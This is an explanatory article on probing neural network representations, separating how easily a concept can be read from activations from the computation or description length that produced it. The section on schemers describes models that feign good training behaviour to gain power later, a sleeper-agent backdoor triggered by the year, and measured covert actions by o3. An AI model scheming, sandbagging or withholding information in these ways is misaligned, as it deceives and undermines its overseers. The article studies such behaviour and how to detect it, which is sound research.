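# Readout complexity and computational cost of learned representations

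## Representations, probes and the question about schemers

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a prediction of the next word, by computing many intermediate numbers. Researchers can often read concepts off those numbers, such as the grammatical category of a word or whether a picture shows a cat or a dog. How easily a concept can be read is separate from how much computation the network did to make it easy to read. This distinction matters in AI safety because some people in the field worry that training could produce a system that behaves well only in order to gain power later, and part of the case for that worry rests on a claim about which goals are "simple" for a network to have.

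### Weights, activations and layers

Training sets a network's weights, which then stay the same for every input. The activations are the numbers the network computes with those weights for a particular input, such as a sentence or image, so they change from one input to the next.

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then transforms each token's vector separately. The vector for "bat" may start with features of both sport and animals, and lose the animal features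 if "baseball" appears earlier in the passage. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

Layers add to the vector rather than replacing it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the activations at any layer as the starting vector plus everything the attention and feed-forward steps have contributed up to that point. Information from an early layer can therefore survive to a late one even if nothing in the late layer uses it. A layer can work only with what earlier layers have already written, so a result that takes several steps in sequence cannot appear until the network has run that many steps.

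A representation, in what follows, means the activations at one layer, considered as carrying information about some concept.

### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable across different contexts. "Financial institution" is a concept, although a reader may need the rest of the sentence to tell whether the word "bank" expresses it. A network may also have concepts that people have no word for, but most research is on the ones people can name.

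Individual neurons, each a single number in the representation, commonly respond to several seemingly unrelated concepts, so looking for a concept in one neuron often fails. Researchers therefore look at combinations of neurons, the simplest of which is a direction.

The activations at a layer can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each activation. Suppose there were only two activations, and a concept was present whenever the first was larger than the second. The concept couldn't be detected from either activation alone, but the first minus the second would be positive whenever it was present. This difference measures how far the point lies along the direction with coefficients 1 and −1. A real layer has far more activations, but the arithmetic is the same. Each activation is multiplied by a fixed coefficient, and the sum of the products is taken as the strength of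 the concept.

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks represent concepts in this way. Its strong form covers all concepts, and its weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues find a good deal of support for the weak form. Simple linear methods detect many concepts, and adding a direction to the activations can change a model's behaviour in the expected way. They also list counterexamples, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Even a direction that changes behaviour as expected may not be the whole representation. For example, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests is one way the model represents refusal, but there may be others.

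Directions could also explain how a network holds so many concepts at once. A thousand-dimensional space has room for only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but it has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues stress that large language models' use of these nearly perpendicular directions is still a hypothesis.

### What a probe does

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations while the network stays fixed. To build one, they run the network on labeled examples and record the activations at a chosen layer. They then train the probe to predict the labels and test it on unseen examples. The most common type, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum of the activations and, for a yes-or-no concept, applies a threshold. Training a linear probe therefore means searching for a direction in activation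 space. Researchers can also use a small neural network as the probe, which will find some concepts that no single direction captures.

*Probing Classifiers* (2021) traces the method to work by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues in 2015, who trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from vectors representing individual words. The name "linear classifier probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which also found that a linear probe separated the classes better at each successive layer of the networks it tested. Training required linear separability only at the last layer, so the steady improvement across earlier layers was a side effect.

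Neuroscientists also use probes on brains, and call them decoders. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) considers a linear decoder that has to tell cats from dogs. If it is trained on only one picture of each, it will succeed almost anywhere in the visual system, including the retina, because any two pictures produce different patterns of activity. A harder test is to train it on pictures of some cats and dogs and then try it on pictures of others. This should fail on the retina. The retina does carry the information, since the animal's vision has no other source, but the patterns for the two categories are too tangled for a linear decoder to separate. Later regions of the brain put the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick out, and neuroscientists sometimes call such information "explicit".

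Probes are appealing for AI safety because they examine a model's activations rather than only its behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a deliberately implanted flaw that makes it behave normally until a trigger appears in its input, such as the year 2024 in place of 2023, and then follow a harmful policy. The researchers wrote pairs of short dialogues in which an assistant is asked whether it is doing something dangerous and answers yes in one version and no in the other. They averaged the model's activations over the "yes" versions and over the "no" versions, and used the difference as their direction. Although the dialogues contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, this direction distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs with a score above 99% on AUROC, a standard measure on which guessing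 scores 50%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two sets of activations being so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them. The result is encouraging for detection, but it does not show how the model computed the difference or whether it used that direction in choosing what to do.

### Schemers and the models they resemble

The makers of the model in that experiment gave it a flaw on purpose, but the larger worry is a flaw that nobody intended. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training as a means to gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs, in the service of goals that extend beyond the training episode. An episode is roughly the period over which training pushes the model to take the consequences of its actions into account. Carlsmith considers only models that it makes sense to describe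 as making and executing plans in pursuit of objectives, and talk of a model's "goals" is shorthand for that description.

Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an episode, and adjust its weights so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more likely. At least three different kinds of model would collect the coins:

- A model that pursues the specified goal collects gold coins because gold coins are its goal. Carlsmith calls this a "training saint".
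- A reward-on-the-episode seeker has the reward itself as its goal, and collects coins because coins bring reward.
- A schemer has some other goal, such as making paperclips over all time. It represents the fact that it is in training, and collects coins because a high reward now improves its chances of power later.

Carlsmith compares the first two to engineers in a widget company, one who simply tries to make good widgets and another who cares about getting good performance reviews. He compares the schemer to an engineer wired to a machine that continually adjusts her brain to improve her widgets. She would rather compose music, but she engineers as well as she can in the hope that the machine will then leave her musical values alone. Similarly, the most common explanation for why a schemer would seek reward is that training changes models that score badly, so scoring well protects the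 schemer's goal. This explanation may not hold, since training might keep altering a model's goals even while it scores well. Carlsmith's gut estimate was that training an advanced, goal-directed model with the standard methods of 2023 would produce a schemer about 25% of the time.

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes controlled tests in which OpenAI and Apollo Research measured covert actions, meaning deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information, as a proxy for scheming. Before any training against such behaviour, the model o3 took covert actions at a rate of 13%.

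### Why training scores may not decide between them

In the coin example, all three models do the same thing, so they can all receive the same reward, and the reward can't determine which one training produces. The same problem arises with models that aren't schemers. If every gold object in training happens to be a coin, a model whose goal is gold things in general will also score perfectly, and the difference will show only when it encounters other gold objects, such as gold cupcakes.

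When several models fit the training data equally well, which one training produces may depend partly on chance or on the order in which the model learned things. The rest is inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to prefer some of these solutions over others. The standard illustration is a row of dots that lie roughly on a line. A straight line fits them, but so do infinitely many complicated curves. If a process reliably returns the straight line, its bias towards that line did not come from the dots.

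Real networks show signs of such biases. Sometimes a network makes no errors on its training examples but many on new ones, and then improves on the new ones with further training. Correcting errors on the training examples cannot explain the improvement, because there were none left. One possible explanation, which Carlsmith mentions, is that longer training gives the inductive bias more time to work.

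Carlsmith also separates two ways in which simplicity could matter. Training might be biased toward simple solutions, in addition to selecting for reward. Or a simple goal might take up fewer of the network's weights and leave more of them free for earning reward, in which case the models would not score quite equally and training would select the simpler goal because it led to higher reward. Carlsmith finds the second account more compelling, but both depend heavily on what counts as simple.

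### Three things that "simple" could mean

One argument for expecting schemers is that training favours simple solutions, and a schemer's goal can be simpler than a non-schemer's because so many different goals would lead a schemer to behave well in training. Assessing this argument requires a way to measure a goal's simplicity, and a probe seems to offer one. If a weighted sum of a model's activations is enough to read off "honesty" or "reward", one might infer that the concept is simple for that model and that a goal built on it would be simple too.

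That conclusion is premature, because a probe measures how easily information can be read from a layer, not how much computation produced it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas write that decoding "reveals the products, not the process" of computation. For example, a language model's next-token prediction can be read easily from its last layer, but every earlier layer helped compute it.

Carlsmith complains that discussions of simplicity in this area are often too vague about which notion they mean. The complaint also applies to discussions of probes, which involve at least three quantities. The readout complexity of a concept is the size of the probe, or the amount of labelled data, needed to decode the concept from a given representation. The computational cost is the number of operations and serial steps the network uses at run time to get from the input to that representation. The description length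 is the number of bits, or roughly the number of weights, needed to specify the computation that produces the representation.

A probe gives the most direct evidence about readout complexity. An argument that schemers have simpler goals, or that they waste time on extra reasoning, may depend on one of the other two quantities, in which case a successful probe would be evidence about the wrong one. We therefore need to know which of the three quantities each argument depends on, and how much we can learn about the others by measuring one.

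## Readout complexity: how hard a concept is to decode from activations

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of how easy a concept is to decode. Two probes can reach the same accuracy on the same activations even though one has a hundred times as many parameters, or needed a hundred times as many labelled examples. Some researchers therefore fix the kind of probe and measure how well it can predict the concept. Others count the bits needed to learn the concept from the activations.

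### Information that a limited observer can use

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) fix the kind of probe. They start from a prediction game in which an observer predicts a variable Y and may see side information X. For a probe, Y is the label for a concept and X is the activations at one layer. The observer assigns a probability to each possible label, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct one. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit if that probability was 50%, 2 bits if it was 25%, and zero if it was 100%.

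The observer must choose its prediction rule from a set V, called the predictive family, such as all linear probes. Each rule f in V takes either a set of activations x or an empty input ∅, which stands for having no side information. It returns a probability distribution over the labels, written f[x] or f[∅].

Xu and colleagues place one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. If some rule in V can output a distribution P, V must also contain a rule that outputs P for every input, including the empty one. The observer can therefore always ignore the activations, so seeing them never makes its best prediction worse. Linear probes satisfy this condition because one whose weights are all zero gives the same answer for every input.

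The conditional V-entropy is the lowest expected loss that any rule in V can reach, or come arbitrarily close to, when the observer sees the activations:

H_V(Y|X) = the minimum over f in V of the expected value of −log f[x](y)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label y. H_V(Y) is the same quantity when the observer sees nothing, so f[∅] replaces f[x]. The V-information is the difference between the two:

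I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

It measures how much the activations improve the best prediction available to an observer restricted to V.

Two familiar measures are special cases of V-information. If V contains every possible rule, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. If Y is a number and V contains only rules that predict a bell curve of fixed width centered on a linear function of X, V-information equals the variance of Y times R², the share of that variance that a linear regression explains.

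Adding rules to V cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. For a yes-or-no label, any reasonable family already allows every constant prediction, so H_V(Y) stays the same and a larger family always gives at least as much V-information. Researchers estimate V-information by training probes on a limited sample. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the estimation error that typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. The bound is looser for richer families, so a large probe needs more data to give a reliable score.

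### How computation creates usable information

An army's encrypted messages carry a great deal of Shannon information about its plans, because an opponent who intercepted them could decrypt them with unlimited computing power. Decrypting them adds no Shannon information because, by the data processing inequality, no function of X can carry more Shannon information about Y than X itself does.

An analyst without the key can learn little about a sender's plans from an encrypted message. V-information captures this. Let V be a set of ordinary rules for interpreting language, and let t be the decryption algorithm, which is not in V. The encrypted text X then has almost no V-information about the plans, while the decrypted text t(X) may have a lot. Decryption creates usable information without increasing the Shannon information.

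The same thing can happen between two layers of a network. Suppose a layer has two activations, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a concept is present when exactly one of them is 1. Under this loss, a linear probe does best by predicting 50% every time, so the layer holds no linear V-information about the concept. A small nonlinear probe can compute the concept exactly, so it finds 1 bit. If the next layer computes the concept and stores it in a single activation, the linear V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the Shannon information is 1 bit at both layers. A linear probe at the later layer would still find 1 bit if the network had needed fifty steps to compute the concept instead of one.

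In this example, neither activation is informative by itself. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) build a different measure on this observation in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*. Their measure is the average number of neurons an observer has to look at together to get a piece of information about the label. In small image classifiers, this number fell over training and from one hidden layer to the next. Computing it exactly is feasible only for small layers, because the number of terms grows from 7,579 with five neurons to over 7.8 million with six. Probes scale better, which helps explain why they are more common.

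### The same activations, two answers

Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations and a concept is present in half of the inputs. Without the activations, the best prediction is a 50% chance that the concept is present, which gives an expected loss of 1 bit. Suppose also that the best linear probe reduces the expected loss to 0.2 bits, and the best probe with one hidden layer of 100 units reduces it to 0.05 bits.

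| Probe | Parameters | Remaining loss | V-information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 4,097 | 0.2 bits | 0.8 bits |
| One hidden layer, 100 units | 409,801 | 0.05 bits | 0.95 bits |

The linear probe has one weight for each activation plus a constant. The larger probe has 409,600 weights leading into its 100 hidden units, a constant for each unit, one weight leading out of each unit and a final constant. It has about a hundred times as many parameters as the linear probe and extracts 0.15 bits more.

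Both V-information figures are correct, but a claim that the layer "contains 0.8 bits about the concept" is incomplete without the predictive family. The gap between the two figures is harder to interpret. The network may represent some instances of the concept in a form that no single direction captures. Or the larger probe may have computed the concept for those instances from other information in the activations, in which case a reader might credit the network with part of the probe's computation.

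### Did the probe learn the concept?

Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this second possibility in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector depending on the rest of the sentence. They trained the probes on about 40,000 sentences to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags.

Alongside the real task, Hewitt and Liang set a control task with meaningless labels. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, they drew one of the 45 tags at random and gave it to every occurrence of the word, so "cat" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence. ELMo could not have learned these tags, because the researchers made them up afterwards. A probe could succeed only by recognising the word from its activations and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its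 accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe was more accurate than the linear one by a tenth of a percentage point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence of what ELMo had learned. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units removed much of the memorisation and barely reduced real accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way of restraining probes, did not reliably help. The linear probe also memorised a lot, getting the arbitrary tag right for 71% of words.

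Small probes were less accurate on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. A probe with one hidden layer reached 92.3%, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. The larger probe also scored 93.0% on the control version, so its selectivity was slightly negative, but Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some information about sentence structure.

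Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes predicted part of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but their selectivity was higher on the second layer (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that a probe can use it as a shortcut because most words are usually used as only one part of speech.

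### Counting the bits needed to learn a concept

To use selectivity, researchers have to search for a probe that is accurate on the real task and inaccurate on the control task. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, propose a measure that also accounts for the effort needed to learn the task.

Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of examples, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If there are K possible labels and she uses no probe, each label takes log₂ K bits. A probe that predicts the labels well shortens the message, because a label to which it gives probability p takes only −log₂ p bits. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total message length has to cover both the probe and the labels.

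Voita and Titov call this total, which measures readout complexity, the description length of the labels given the representation. The network's own description length is a separate quantity that their method does not measure. We use "codelength" for Alice's total to distinguish the two.

They calculate it in two ways. With the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly. She and Bob agree beforehand on a distribution α over possible weights, and training then produces a distribution β, which expresses how precisely each weight needs to be known. The codelength is

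KL(β‖α) − the expected value, over weights drawn from β, of Σ log₂ p(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The first term measures how far β has moved from α, which is the number of bits needed to send the probe. The second is the number of bits needed to send the labels. The more precisely a weight must be set to keep the predictions accurate, the more bits it takes to send. Voita and Titov's version also removes hidden units the probe doesn't need, so the units that remain show how large a probe the task required.

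With the online code, Alice never sends the weights. She and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and the training procedure. She sends a first block of labels without a probe, and they each train the same probe on that block. She uses that probe to encode the next block, both retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until all the labels are sent. If a probe can learn a concept from a few examples, Alice needs few bits per label from early on.

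Suppose Alice has 800 yes-or-no labels and sends them in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. The table compares a representation that makes the concept easy to learn with one that makes it hard.

| Labels in block | Easy: bits per label | Easy: total | Hard: bits per label | Hard: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 200 | 0.4 | 80 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 400 | 0.2 | 80 | 0.5 | 200 |
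| **800** | | **320** | | **555** |

Without a probe, either message would take 800 bits. Suppose that probes trained on all 800 labels are equally accurate on the two representations, with a loss of 0.1 bits per label. Their final accuracy would not differ, although one message is 235 bits longer than the other. Voita and Titov estimate how many bits of each message are due to the probe by subtracting the number needed to encode the labels with the fully trained probe, which here is 80. That leaves 240 bits for the easy representation and 475 for the hard one.

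The two codes agreed closely on Hewitt and Liang's tasks. On ELMo's first layer, a large probe with two hidden layers scored 97.5% on parts of speech and 91.9% on the control task. The online codelength was 96 kilobits for parts of speech and 515 for the control task, and the variational codelengths were 85 and 470. The probe for each task started with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. Pruning left 55 and 35 units for parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for the control task.

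The difference is clearest in ELMo's initial word vectors, which ignore context. The probe was more accurate on the control task (96.3%) than on part-of-speech tagging (93.7%). This makes sense because the word alone determines its control tag, whereas the part of speech of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But the codelength was much longer for the control task, at 302 kilobits against 173, because no short rule describes a list of arbitrary tags. Across ten probe settings, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight, while the codelength was shorter for part-of-speech tagging in all ten.

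### Trained and random networks

Probes can also do surprisingly well on a network that has learned nothing. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random matrices. They then compared the trained and random versions on seven language tasks. These are the results for four of them at the first layer above the word vectors, using the online code:

| Task | Accuracy, trained | Accuracy, random | Kilobits, trained | Kilobits, random |
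|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% | 95.7% | 192 | 294 |
| Type of phrase | 86.4% | 77.6% | 570 | 1,081 |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 94.0% | 90.3% | 74 | 106 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 92.9% | 90.7% | 51 | 65 |

For parts of speech, training raised accuracy by only about two points, while the message for the random network was 53% longer than for the trained one. Some of this contrast comes from the scale, since accuracies near 100% hide the fact that the random network made almost twice as many errors (4.3% against 2.2%). But for the type of phrase, the codelengths add information missing from the accuracies, because the random layers shortened the message by only 6% from the 1,149 kilobits that the word vectors alone required, while the trained layers halved it.

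The code was almost always shorter for the trained network, but when the task was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing, the variational code at the second layer was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8). The online code was still shorter for the trained network in that case.

The trained and random networks have the same architecture and perform the same number of operations on each sentence, so the difference in readability must come from which computation the weights specify, not from the amount of computation.

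### The number of labels matters too

Researchers who measure codelength don't have to search for a probe setting, but they still have to decide how many labels to encode. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) show in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* that this choice can reverse the ranking of two representations.

In one example, each input is a string of bits, and the label records whether a hidden subset of those bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the correct label, sometimes flipped at random, and the other is the raw string. A learner can use the noisy label immediately but can never predict perfectly from it. The raw string is useless at first, but with enough examples, a learner suited to the problem can work out exactly which bits matter.

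Suppose, for example, that the flips happen 10% of the time and the string has 100 bits. The noisy label then adds about 0.47 bits to the message for every example. The raw string adds about 1 bit per example for roughly the first hundred examples and almost nothing afterwards, so its total message becomes the shorter of the two after about 210 examples.

Whitney and colleagues recommend first choosing a target loss that counts as solving the task. Researchers can then report either the number of labels a probe needs to reach the target or the total loss above the target that the probe accumulates while learning. Neither figure depends on the size of the dataset, provided it is large enough for the probe to reach the target. If no probe reaches the target, it is too early to rank the representations.

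### Should probes be small or strong?

Hewitt and Liang's results seem to favour small probes, but Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find, however large.

Their argument starts from the view that probing is an attempt to estimate Shannon information. The uncertainty about the label, minus a probe's expected loss, cannot exceed the Shannon information the activations contain about the label, so every probe gives a lower bound and the best probe gives the closest one. On this view, it makes no sense to ask whether the representation encodes the concept or the probe learned it, because a probe could not learn to predict the label from the activations if the information were not there.

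Pimentel and colleagues point out that BERT, another early language model, almost certainly produces different activations for any two different sentences. One could therefore in principle recover the sentence from the activations, so they contain exactly as much Shannon information about grammar as the sentence does. Researchers using a perfect probe would learn something about language but nothing about BERT. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field needs a rigorous definition of how easy information is to extract. They claim that nobody had tried to provide one, but mention the work of Xu and colleagues as a possible exception.

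Experiments by Pimentel and colleagues show how hard it is to measure information without also measuring ease of extraction. They probed for parts of speech in eleven languages, comparing BERT with fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. BERT's activations determine which word they belong to, so they can't hold less Shannon information than fastText's vectors. Yet BERT did better in only five of the languages. In Turkish, the best probe on BERT left 0.36 bits of uncertainty, while the best probe on fastText left 0.23. Pimentel and colleagues attribute such results to the difficulty of learning from a finite training set. Although they tried to use the strongest possible probe, they still measured what a particular kind of probe could learn from a particular amount of data.

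They also object to control tasks. The ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is a look-up table, so choosing probes for selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising. But knowing a language involves a good deal of memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a different problem. It tests a method that obtains the labels by prompting the language model. The method scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe itself.

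*Pareto Probing* (2020), also by Pimentel, with Saphra and colleagues, rejects both extremes. It shows that if simplicity were all that mattered, the best representation would be a "one-hot" vector, which has one entry for each word in the vocabulary and records only which word is present. A look-up table that stores each word's tag from the training data gets 86% of English parts of speech right. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, one-hot and fastText vectors gave better part-of-speech accuracy than BERT at every level of complexity, when the researchers measured complexity by the size of a linear probe's weights.

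*Pareto Probing* therefore recommends plotting the best accuracy achieved at each level of probe complexity, and using harder tasks. When the task was to parse whole English sentences into grammatical trees, BERT's curve had a summary score of 0.57, compared with 0.40 for fastText. BERT also scored higher in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi, where it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27. *Pareto Probing* cautions that no measure of probe complexity is neutral. The variational code has the same weakness, since a researcher can favour some probes by choosing the distribution α.

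A curve of probe performance against probe size, or against the number of labels, captures readout complexity much better than the performance of the strongest probe alone. V-information for a stated probe family is one point on such a curve. Using the strongest probe makes sense for estimating Shannon information, but Shannon information doesn't measure how easily a concept can be decoded. Encryption, for example, preserves a message's Shannon information while making the message unreadable.

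### How researchers use these measures now

According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), researchers typically train a lightweight, usually linear, probe and treat its accuracy as a proxy for how accessible the information is. Barez and colleagues present control tasks as a baseline for interpreting that accuracy, and warn that a probe with low selectivity may have relied on spurious features.

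Newer studies design their controls to test for a specific shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an activation vector from a model's written-out reasoning will work when the researchers insert it elsewhere. Vectors from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among vectors from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

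Researchers also still compare small probes with large ones. *Refit the Probe* (2026) repeats one of its analyses with a hidden layer added to the probe. The larger probe did slightly better on one group of models (0.969 against 0.961 in one Transformer layer) and generally worse on another (0.525 against 0.560 in a comparable case). Since a probe with a hidden layer can imitate a linear one, the lower score must come from the difficulty of training it. If a larger probe scores no higher, that is some evidence that the linear probe wasn't missing much, but a training failure could produce the same result.

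*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) applies the online code outside language, to a time-series model, and includes a control task whose labels a good probe should be unable to compress.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, extend this method from probes to fine-tuning, which trains the model's own weights further. They want to know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already had or teaches it a new one. Their measure is the online codelength of the training labels minus the number of bits needed to encode the same number of new labels with the final model. With the figures from the example above, and assuming a loss of 0.1 bits on new labels, the result would again be 240 bits for the easy case and 475 for the hard one. For random labels it is close to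 zero, because the model can't learn anything from them that helps it predict new ones. Donoway and colleagues consider the distinction important for safety because people with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a capability that takes few bits.

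## Computational cost and description length: what it takes to produce a representation

If a probe can read the product of two numbers from a layer, the network may have computed the product or stored it during training. Storing every answer takes more weights but fewer steps than multiplying. People use "complexity" for both description length and computational cost, although one can rise while the other falls.

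### Three ways to multiply

Suppose a machine has to multiply any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. It could store all 100 × 100 = 10,000 products in a table. The largest product, 9,801, takes 14 bits, so the table takes about 140,000 bits. The machine could then find any answer with one lookup.

Schoolchildren memorise only the products of single digits and combine them. To multiply 47 by 36 this way, a machine looks up 4 × 3, 4 × 6, 7 × 3 and 7 × 6. It adds 24 tens and 21 tens to get 450, adds 12 hundreds and 42 to get 1,242, and then adds the two sums to get 1,692. The four lookups can all happen at once, as can the first two of the three additions, so the machine needs only three serial steps. Its table has 100 entries of 7 bits each, or 700 bits.

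A third machine has no table. It multiplies 47 by 36 by adding 47 to a running total 36 times. This makes its program very short, but it can need up to 99 additions in a row.

| Method | Bits to write down | Operations per product | Serial steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | about 140,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Digit by digit | about 1,000 | 7 | 3 |
| Repeated addition | about 100 | up to 99 | up to 99 |

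These figures assume 300 bits of instructions for the digit method and 100 for repeated addition, on a machine that can already add. If all three machines wrote their answers in the same format, a probe trained on the answers would do equally well on each.

### The shortest program

The standard measure of description length is Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, defines it for a string x as

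K(x) = the minimum of l(p) over all programs p for which U(p) = x

Here U is a fixed universal computer, which can run any program, and l(p) is the length of the program in bits. A string of a million ones has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short program can print it. For most strings, no program that prints the string is much shorter than the string itself.

Switching to a different universal computer changes K(x) by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) gives the length of a Python interpreter written in C++ as an example. This constant is negligible for a very long string, but it could be larger than the description of a simple concept.

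Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program, which need not be the one a machine uses. The table of 10,000 products takes 140,000 bits, but its Kolmogorov complexity is at most a few hundred bits on our machine, because a short program can generate every entry by repeated addition. An ordinary computer could store the short program, run it once to fill in the table, and look up answers afterward. A trained network that answers from a table has to keep the whole table in its weights. Calling what a network has learned "simple" could therefore describe either the function it computes or its weights.

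No algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x. A search may find shorter and shorter programs, but in general it can't prove that no shorter one exists. Practical estimates of description length are therefore usually upper bounds.

### Adding the running time

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so a program that takes a billion years counts as simple if it is short. Levin (2026), in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a repost of a paper from 1984, gives a measure that includes time. In bits, it is

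Kt(x) = the minimum of l(p) + log₂ t(p) over all programs p that output x

where t(p) is the number of steps the program takes. Doubling the running time adds as much to Kt as lengthening the program by one bit.

The logarithm comes from the time needed to find a program by search. Suppose a search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p a fraction 2^−l(p) of the time. A program of length l that needs t steps finishes after about 2^l × t steps of the whole search, the base-2 logarithm of which is l + log₂ t. Hutter points out that this makes Kt computable, unlike K, although the search is far too slow to use in practice.

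Levin defines Kt for strings, but the same sum can rank the three ways of multiplying. The full table scores about 140,000, the digit method about 1,003 and repeated addition about 107. Repeated addition has the best (lowest) score even though it is the slowest, because its 99 steps add fewer than 7 bits. A program that is 20 bits shorter than another can take a million times as long and still have about the same score. A low Kt is therefore mostly evidence of a short program, and the computation may still be slow.

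### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett wanted a measure that would identify objects that only a long computation could have produced. In *Complexity in the Universe*, he calls this measure logical depth.

According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), Bennett first considered defining an object's depth as the running time of its shortest program, but saw that a difference of a few bits could then make an object count as deep. The shortest program might be very slow, while one only a few bits longer, such as a program that simply prints the object, might be very fast. His next definition allowed any program up to s bits longer than the shortest.

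The definition in *Complexity in the Universe* uses probabilities instead. Let P(x) be the probability that a universal computer outputs x when it runs a random program, and let P_t(x) be the probability that it does so within t steps. Then x is "t deep with b bits confidence" if

P_t(x) / P(x) < 2^−b

With b = 10, for example, programs that run in fewer than t steps contribute less than 1/1,024 of the total probability of producing x, so it would be implausible for x to have arisen that quickly.

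A random string is shallow by this definition, because the quickest way to produce it is to print it directly, and no other program is much shorter. A string of zeros is also shallow, because a short loop prints it quickly. The second million digits of pi may be deep, because they look random and the known short program for them also has to calculate the first million. But nobody has proved that no program for them is both short and fast.

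This depth would barely affect Kt. If a 1,000-bit program took a trillion steps to produce a string, its running time would contribute only 40 of the 1,040 bits.

Under Bennett's stricter definition, as explained in *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a string is deep if every program that computes it in a reasonable time is compressible. A program can gain speed by being longer than necessary, for example by storing a multiplication table. Multiplying two-digit numbers isn't a deep problem, since the digit method is both short and fast, but the extra length could save far more time on a harder problem.

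Bennett distinguishes depth from age. An old rock may contain evidence of how long ago it solidified, but it is not deep if a computer could simulate its ageing quickly. Likewise, a concept may appear in a late layer of a network even though a few operations could have computed it.

### Circuit size and depth

Kt and logical depth assume a universal computer that can run any program. A network has a fixed set of operations, so a circuit models it more closely. A circuit is a diagram of simple operations, called gates, in which the output of one gate can feed into others but never loops back. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. If every gate had its own processor, depth would determine how long the computation took.

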